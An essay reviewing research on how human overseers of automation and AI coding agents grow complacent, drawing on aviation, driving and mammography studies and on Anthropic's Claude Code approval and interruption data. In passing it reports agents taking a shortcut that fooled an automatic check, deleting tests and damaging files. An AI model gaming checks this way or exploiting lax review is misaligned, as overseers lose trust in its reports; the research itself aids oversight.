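If a fault is visible only to someone who checks, unchecked work provides no evidence of faults. An overseer who checks 58 actions, finds no faults, and lets another 1,000 through unread may feel that she has seen 1,058 successes. Counting them all would lower her estimate of the chance of a fault to 1/1,060, but her evidence still supports only 1/60. Research on older forms of automation describes a similar pattern, called automation complacency, in which people check a system too little because it has usually worked.

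Too much trust is harder to correct than too little. An overseer who overestimates the fault rate keeps checking, and can relax when she finds few faults. If she underestimates it, she stops checking and no longer sees the evidence that would change her mind, unless a fault surfaces in some other way or someone plants test faults. Too much trust can also lose more time. In Lijo's example, overestimating the fault rate tenfold loses about 7 minutes per draft, while underestimating it tenfold loses 33.

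Lijo also tested the effect of a false belief on an AI model that checked briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the correct rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the correct rate. People may not respond as sharply, but the experiment shows that a mistaken belief about reliability can make checking fail even when the reviewer's ability and incentives stay the same.

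### Telling the mechanisms apart

Habituation, rare faults, learning and risk compensation can all operate in the same overseer, but they imply different responses to a change in conditions. In the table below, "rarer prompts" means that the agent asks about fewer actions of the same kind. An "unseen safeguard" is a filter, unknown to the overseer, that stops some faults before they reach her. "Higher stakes" means that a missed fault would have worse consequences for her.

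| Mechanism | Prompts become rarer | Faults become more frequent | A safeguard works unseen | Stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Her attention to each prompt partly recovers | Little change while prompts look the same | No change | Little change while prompts look the same |
| Rarity of faults | No change if the same share of prompts is faulty | She misses a smaller share of faults and raises more false alarms | She misses a larger share of the faults that remain | She may miss somewhat fewer |
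| Learning from successes | No recovery, because her estimate stays the same | She checks more once she notices the faults | She gradually checks less as she sees fewer faults | She checks more |
| Risk compensation | No change unless she thinks something else now protects her | She takes more care if she notices the danger | No change | She takes more care |

Adding a safeguard without telling the overseer separates learning from risk compensation, because she can notice that faults have become rarer but can't respond to protection she doesn't know about. Conversely, if she were told about a safeguard that does nothing and her care fell immediately, before she had any new experience of the agent, only risk compensation would explain it. Habituation is the easiest to isolate, by changing how the prompt looks without changing its meaning or the danger.

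Raising the stakes is a less decisive test. An overseer who weighs effort against benefit should respond immediately, but one who has trouble seeing rare faults may be unable to. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering a larger reward for rare targets helped people find them, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. One of the mammography researchers argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over how they search for rare things. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

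The mechanisms are hard to distinguish in ordinary work without a deliberate change of this kind. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either.

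Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But under the checking rule, reviewers with good reason to expect fewer faults should inspect less. The number of comments is also a poor measure of inspection, because a careful reviewer finds less to comment on in better code. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved. Independently counting the faults in early and late pull requests, including approved ones, would show whether reviewers were responding to better code or letting more faults through.

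## People who get used to supervising automation

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers of AI-written code were letting more faults through, because nobody knew how many faults the code contained. Researchers who study autopilots and control rooms avoid this problem by making simulated automation fail at chosen moments and counting how many failures the people supervising it catch. These experiments usually last a few hours. Studies of partly automated cars follow drivers for weeks or months, but they mostly measure how attentive the drivers are, because researchers can't safely make cars fail on public roads.

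### Automation complacency and automation bias

Complacency, or checking too little, comes from "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", according to a NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents quoted in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for letting a system's advice replace one's own look at the evidence. The typical result is that a person follows wrong advice.

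A programmer is complacent if she stops watching her agent after months without trouble and doesn't notice when it overwrites a configuration file. She shows automation bias if the agent tells her that a failing test is out of date and she lets the agent delete the test before she has read it. The two often occur together, since people who follow wrong advice have often failed to check it.

Wrong advice from an automated aid can leave people worse off than no advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the aircraft. An automated aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without an aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an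 action than when it only identified where the ice was.

Radiologists have a similar problem with current AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published in July 2026, in which Adnan Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of people reading mammograms. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. They looked at those cases less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers coped well when the AI flagged a cancer that wasn't there. Readers have a reason to look again after a false alarm, but not after a false all-clear. The study examined responses to a single suggestion, so it doesn't show whether months of use make the effect stronger.

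### How steady automation makes people miss failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, balanced the fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that monitored the aircraft's gauges.

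The 1992 report describes what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments, with 24 participants. In every ten-minute block, a pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position 16 times. Usually the program detected the drift, lit a red warning light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The program caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 drifts in each block, a rate that stayed constant for some participants and switched every block for the others. The researchers told everyone that the program was imperfect and needed supervision.

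In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the program's failures they caught. In every later block, people whose program varied in reliability caught significantly more. They were catching over 80% after the fourth block, while people with the constant program kept catching few. In the 1993 paper, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. There was no gap when watching the gauges was the only job, because people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this task therefore depended on having other work to do, as most people who supervise an AI agent do.

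The rarity of failures doesn't explain the result well. Participants whose program caught 14 malfunctions in each block had two left to find, and those whose program caught 9 had seven, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they found, though they were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The researchers' explanation was that when a device always behaves the same way, people form a view of it early and stop questioning that view. The design may also have helped mistaken views last, because a malfunction that nobody caught reset itself after ten seconds, so participants could miss one without ever finding out.

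For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without changing the display. People who had used the constant program caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those who had used the variable one. Using the constant program for 100 minutes had affected how they watched the gauges even after it was off.

Whether this complacency cancels the benefit of automation depends on how many malfunctions the automation catches. Suppose a person working alone would catch 80% of malfunctions and so miss 20%. If a program catches 14 out of 16, only 12.5% go uncaught even if the person never checks, so the two together can't do worse than the person alone. If the program catches 9 out of 16, it misses about 44%, and the person would have to catch more than half of those to match what they could do alone.

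### Experts, practice and objections to the concept

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias also affects both groups, as well as people working in teams, and that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

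This is evidence against the simplest version of the rival argument, that several hundred sessions are enough to make someone a better overseer. But in these studies an expert is someone skilled at the work, such as an experienced pilot, and practice means more time on the task, neither of which is the same as failure knowledge. Experiments that give people failure knowledge directly have had better results, though only for some kinds of failure.

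Critics have also questioned whether a missed failure proves complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would look at each gauge, because someone with three jobs has to neglect something. A participant who missed a drifting pointer might have divided her attention sensibly and been unlucky. The 1992 results are partial evidence against this objection. People with the variable program caught more failures without reacting more slowly or doing significantly worse at steering or fuel management, so the others could apparently have caught more without a visible drop in performance elsewhere.

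Researchers have not settled on definitions for some of the terms. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* discusses a related term, "automation failure", and describes benefits of allowing several definitions. The term's limits become clear as researchers count more things as part of the system. The more serious difficulty for an overseer is that not everyone who misses a fault was "checking too little".

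Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the cause, and the students could verify it by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but kept opening more than 90% of those they needed. They seem to have saved effort where it mattered little, except on the most complex faults. Fully verifying those also meant trying out control actions, which students often skipped if their aid carried out the repair for them.

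When the aid then gave its first wrong diagnosis, up to half of the students who had an aid followed it. Of the 18 who did so, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it, so they would have looked careful in an activity log. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. They seem to have kept checking the readings after they had stopped thinking about what the readings showed.

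Loss of skill explains less of this than one might expect. Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic about AI agents partly because of what Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. Manzey and colleagues had their students work without the aid before and after using it. Those with the most automated aid did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, but their ability to diagnose a fault improved about as much as that of students who had never had an aid. In this experiment, at least, people lost out on the skill needed to take over, but they could still have noticed the fault. The experiment lasted only hours, however, and years of disuse may weaken diagnosis as well.

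### Drivers who get used to partial automation

Some cars can steer within their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but still need a driver to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Supervising such a car is among the closest earlier equivalents of supervising an AI agent, and researchers have measured how drivers change as they get used to the system.

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a study for an American charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, compared two groups of drivers. Researchers observed one group for a year in cars they owned, and lent the other group a car for a month (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New Tech Can Create Complacent Drivers*, the owners, who had more experience with the cars' automated systems, were nearly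 twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were on as when they were off. The borrowers were less likely to be distracted with the systems on.

Because the study compared different people, it can't show that anyone's behaviour changed. People who buy such a car may already want to do other things while driving, and people in a borrowed car may be more careful than usual. Comparing each group's driving with the systems on and off removes some of these differences, because a generally careless driver is careless in both conditions. It doesn't remove all of them, because owners may have learned to switch the systems on where driving is easiest and a glance at a phone is least dangerous.

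The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to follow the same people over time. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the IIHS recruited 20 volunteers around Boston and lent each a car for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel or used electronic devices in ways that occupied their hands and eyes.

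IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first about equally attentive with and without automation. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as at the start. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said that drivers who had got used to the system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually (quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement*, 2020).

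The timing helps to separate the effect of experience from the simplest form of risk compensation, in which merely knowing about the protection makes people relax. The drivers had the same system throughout, so that knowledge should have made them less attentive with it from the start. Instead they relaxed as they used it, either because they learned how well it worked or because watching it became dull. The Volvo group had only ten people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

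Later results were less consistent. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) again followed the same drivers over time, in three groups that each drove for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the third group was about as likely to do other things while using Pilot Assist in the first two weeks as in the last two. But those drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. They may have adapted within days, too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to detect, or trusted the system before they drove the car. The groups had different versions of the software, and Reagan could not say whether that explained why their results differed.

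A companion study followed 14 people, none of whom had used partial automation before, as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot reminds inattentive drivers to pay attention, then escalates its warnings, and finally slows the car. IIHS tracked how often drivers triggered each step and concluded that people quickly learn to work around such limits. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems (IIHS)* quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, on the danger of teaching drivers that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

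With experience, these drivers became more skilled at satisfying the alert. A programmer can likewise learn that an agent's permission prompt requires only one key press. A record of nudges or approvals then shows that the user knows how the tool works, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice a fault.

The driver studies therefore support premises 1 and 2 better than the farm studies did, at least for the first weeks with a new system. They don't test premise 3, that less care lets more faults through, because researchers recorded where drivers looked and where they put their hands, but not how often they failed to correct the car. A driver with her hands in her lap may still be watching the road, and one who picks up her phone may do so only on an empty stretch.

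### Training people on failures

If a run of successes makes people relax, showing them failures might prevent it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they had to exclude, using an earlier version of the spacecraft simulation. They warned all of the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training, and the researchers made sure those students knew. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, missed another later, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

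| What the aid did in the test | Students who had only had a warning | Students who had also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

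The warning alone had little effect compared with seeing the aid fail. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had almost caught up, apparently because they had now seen the aid fail too. With about a dozen people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to put down to chance.

The training did not, however, improve the students' response to a wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid miss faults looked at the system more often between alarms, but once an alarm sounded they checked the aid's explanation no more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed people to wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms, so each group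 became more careful only about the kind of failure it had seen.

This specificity can be dangerous. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and came back a week later for a test. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the aid sometimes failed to report faults, and inferred that they could trust it whenever it did report one. Across the whole experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did, so this group had trained for the less damaging problem.

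### Experience of success and experience of failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, compared the effects of an automated aid's successes and failures in one experiment. They trained four groups of 22 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand, then gave them the aid and told them always to cross-check its diagnoses. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start.

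| Earlier experience | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one early failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong advice from 20% to 5%. Whether they had seen 5 successes or 20 made no significant difference, and among students who had seen no failure, those who had seen 20 successes were, if anything, less likely to be misled. Only 11 students followed the wrong advice, so one or two different decisions would have changed these percentages noticeably.

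Changes in students' trust were also a poor guide to changes in their checking. Those who saw an early failure trusted the aid much less at first, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the wrong one. But they kept checking as their trust recovered. They opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure, and neither figure changed significantly over two hours.

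The drivers relaxed over a month, whereas these students kept checking for two hours. Several differences could explain this. The students were clearly told to verify every diagnosis, knew researchers were recording their work, and could check most diagnoses with a few clicks. A driver has to watch the road continuously, and a programmer may need half an hour to read a long diff. People may also need more than two hours of success before they give up a check they have just learned.

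Some of the students kept checking the readings but stopped paying attention to them. Of the 11 who followed the wrong advice, 5 had opened every reading they needed, and 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Across this experiment and the earlier one by Manzey and colleagues, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had all the evidence on their screens, so making them open more files would not have helped.

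An overseer who has used an agent for several hundred sessions has probably seen both successes and failures, so the number of sessions is a poor guide to how she will check its work. The kinds of failures she has noticed matter more. If the agent once deleted the wrong folder, she may read every deletion command for months and still accept its explanation of why a test failed. If its worst faults showed up only in a colleague's work, her experience is like the drivers', because every session seemed to go well.

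## How people change the way they supervise AI agents

Researchers told the engineering students to verify every diagnosis. Most users of AI agents get no such instruction, so they choose their own mix of approving, watching and reviewing. The largest record of how that mix changes with experience comes from Anthropic, which can link Claude Code sessions from the same user.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic grouped interactive sessions by how many the user had already completed, counting only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased over the same range, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's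 next stop, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

### Active monitoring or loss of review

Anthropic attributes this to a change in method. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as a form of active monitoring. A pessimist would say that these users have replaced a check on every action with an occasional glance. Although they interrupt more often than beginners, they still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns contained a fault.

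The change of method could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if the two kinds of session differ enormously. Suppose that each kind has its own interruption rate, which stays the same as users gain experience, and that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of the others, because

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%, and 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%.

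A gap that wide is possible, since users can refuse an approval prompt instead of interrupting. If the real gap is smaller, something else must also have raised the interruption rate. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, as Anthropic suggests, but they may also just have longer turns. In its June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that each prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. If experienced users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions, we would expect about 1.8 times as many interruptions per turn, even if these users watched each action no more closely than before.

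The reasons users interrupt also weaken the case that experienced users monitor agents actively. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their minds. The first group is the most likely to include users who caught a mistake, but some of them may only have been adding a detail they had left out, such as which database to use. If the mix of reasons were the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or corrections would rise with experience from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. Anthropic does not report the reasons by experience, so the extra interruptions could equally come from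 impatience.

Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they asked for a correction once the agent had finished. Someone who reviews finished work closely may never interrupt. The interruption rate stayed stable over time, but this does not contradict Anthropic's result, because individual users could have interrupted more over time while a steady arrival of new users kept the overall rate stable.

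Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These employees were presumably gaining experience too, but they may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. A drop in interventions could therefore reflect either less attentive overseers or a better agent.

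### Who reaches 750 sessions

Anthropic published its study five months after the earliest of these users signed up. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. As in the farm surveys, the experienced group excludes people who gave up, including any who left because the agent had damaged their files.

Such departures could produce the rise in auto-approve even if no user changed their behavior. Suppose that 20% of new users always auto-approve and the rest never do. If the first group were 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of the users who got there. This is plausible because someone who never stops to answer prompts can get through more sessions in a day. Anthropic describes the gradual shift as a sign of accumulating trust, but auto-approve could rise this way without any increase in trust.

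Users who stayed may also have been adjusting the tool to preferences they already had. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so even a user who wanted auto-approve from the start had to find it and turn it on. Auto mode is now the default, so many beginners start with few approval prompts without having chosen that setting, and a similar study today would show a different curve.

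The work and the agent changed too. According to Anthropic's June analysis, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, and the estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%. More ambitious work may need more interruptions, regardless of the user's experience. Newer models may also have made fewer mistakes, so users who stopped using approval prompts may only have been responding to a real drop in risk.

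### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic first reported, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users click through reflexively. If the two counts are comparable, the share of prompts that users refuse has more than halved, from 7% to 3%.

But most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are harmful. The table shows three hypothetical overseers.

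| Overseer | Prompts refused | Approval rate | Harmful commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and refuses when in doubt | 30, including 9 harmful ones | 97% | 90% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 30, including 0.3 harmful ones on average | 97% | 3% |
| Reads every prompt and judges perfectly | 10, all harmful | 99% | 100% |

Approval rates are a poor measure of vigilance, because the best overseer can have the highest rate and a useless one can have the same rate as a useful one. If 1% of commands were harmful, an overseer who went from stopping all of them to stopping none would raise her approval rate by only one percentage point. To find out whether people are careless, researchers have to know which commands were dangerous. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers by planting a dangerous command.

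Users of the same tool, possibly the same people, reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of single commands, so they evidently do not approve everything. A programmer with limited patience might sensibly concentrate on plans, because a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, is written in ordinary language, and can be corrected early enough to prevent an hour of wasted work. The difference between the two rates still overstates how selective people are, because plans probably need changing more often than single commands do. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different library, not because they have spotted a danger. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than other users.

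Many users have changed their settings so that the agent can act without asking them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so roughly a quarter to a half of users have a very broad rule.

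Broad permission rules are more worrying than a deliberate choice of auto-approve, because a user who bypasses all prompts knows that the agent won't ask. A user who has allowed Python, perhaps to avoid being asked about a test script, still sees prompts for other things and may believe that the agent has to ask before it deletes a folder, even though a Python program can delete the folder without a prompt.

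Even users who read approval prompts can find them hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases the user had auto-approved the action, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the reports include only sessions that went wrong, they can't be used to measure how much more dangerous auto-approve is. They do show that some prompts offer little protection because they don't reveal the risk, so users who turn prompts off give up less protection than it may seem.

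### What developers do instead of watching

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that experienced users move from approving agents' actions to actively monitoring them. The team spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week or more. The developers rarely followed the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Those who did look tended to skim, or to notice that a run was taking unusually long. One had found that once an agent went wrong, the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

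The developers put their effort in before and after the agent's run. One constantly improved a file of standing instructions for the agent, and another kept adding to a list of things it must never delete. They based these controls on failures they had met or could imagine, and the controls keep protecting the project when nobody is watching. Counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure this work, so Anthropic's figures may miss one of the main things that experienced users learn to do.

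Afterwards, they relied on shortcuts to review the work. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the summary, or trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Treating the plan as a record of the work makes the 39% rejection rate less reassuring, because a carefully corrected plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it.

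How closely developers checked their agents depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code for serious products, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers also gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to look only at the result instead of watching the agent work.

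A result can look right when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh describe an example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study.) They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents did its ordinary work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, the agent used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

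Because he knew the task well, the lead researcher could check another analysis at a glance. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted the positions of both legs and looked for two opposite waves, which would show whether the agent was analysing the right thing. But this check could not catch every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moved data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame and the plot would still look plausible. Someone watching for signs of trouble would have had no reason to interrupt. These researchers were looking for failures because their job was to test the agents, and a scientist who only wanted the answer would have had less reason to check how the agent reached it.

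### Other agents and the same people over time

Yu and colleagues' study of pull requests avoids one weakness of Anthropic's curve because it follows the same 400 reviewers over time, and it covers several companies' agents. Approvals rose overall as reviewers grew used to an agent, but while 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Approval of GitHub Copilot's code rose by 9.1 percentage points. The rise for Devin was 3.8 points and could be due to chance, and there was no clear change for Codex or Cursor, which had far fewer repeat reviewers.

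Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, because if agents improved over time, later code would deserve approval more often. In a statistical model fitted to each reviewer, the number of earlier reviews predicted approval better than the date did. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer's count of past reviews can only rise over time. The count and the date therefore nearly always increase together, and it is hard for a model to separate their effects.

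Surveys reach users of many agents but rely on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably several times. However, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, far more than the interviews suggest. That is an easy claim to make, and it does not show how often they were watching.

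A better test of Anthropic's explanation is whether people who give an agent more freedom compensate with other precautions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents. They asked how independently the agent worked in 11 kinds of task, such as planning and testing, and how often the developer approved each of seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of task and action, developers who allowed more independence also approved more without close review, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.43). These developers were no more likely than others to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access, so there was no sign that people replace approval prompts with other precautions. Because the developers were surveyed only once, the study can't show how anyone's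 supervision changed.

Developers who read the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about its actions either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code is not a substitute for reviewing actions, because the diff will not show that the agent has read a password file or sent data elsewhere. However, people who inspected diffs were somewhat more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

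### Whether users feel safer

Premise 1, that familiarity lowers the risk an overseer perceives, has some direct support. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". In the survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. But these are recollections and opinions, and no study has measured how dangerous the same users think an agent is in their first week and again in their fiftieth. Familiarity with bad news can also make people more cautious, as it did for another interviewee who had read "horror stories" about agents.

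The evidence is stronger for premise 2, that people who perceive less risk take less care. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 70.1% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. People who adjust their care to the risk they perceive will presumably be less careful when they perceive less of it.

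Yet many people also take little care even when they are worried. Wu and colleagues found that 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands, but those who worried more were no more likely to use safeguards. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Careless users may run into more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Hearing that agents in general go wrong doesn't tell people where their own agent does, and it did not seem to make them read the prompts.

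Premises 1 and 2 therefore describe some overseers but omit a common reason for checking less, the tedium of answering prompts. One practitioner complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster. A programmer who switches off her prompts for that reason may still think the agent is as dangerous as it was when she started using it.

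## Whether experienced overseers catch more errors

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to premise 3, that more faults get through when overseers take less care. Dissanayake and colleagues planted faults in code that an AI agent wrote, and Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a permission prompt.

### Faults that pass the automatic checks

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent whose mistakes the researchers controlled. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

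The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result, or 39%. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes and also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. People were nearly as confident about the timetable function (4.1 out of 5) as about the billing function (4.5).

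Few misses came from not checking at all. Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Often the extra work was too general to help, such as rerunning the example that came with the task. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. The engineering students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis made a similar mistake.

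Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than activity. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Part of the difference in time arises because someone who finds a defect then has to repair it.

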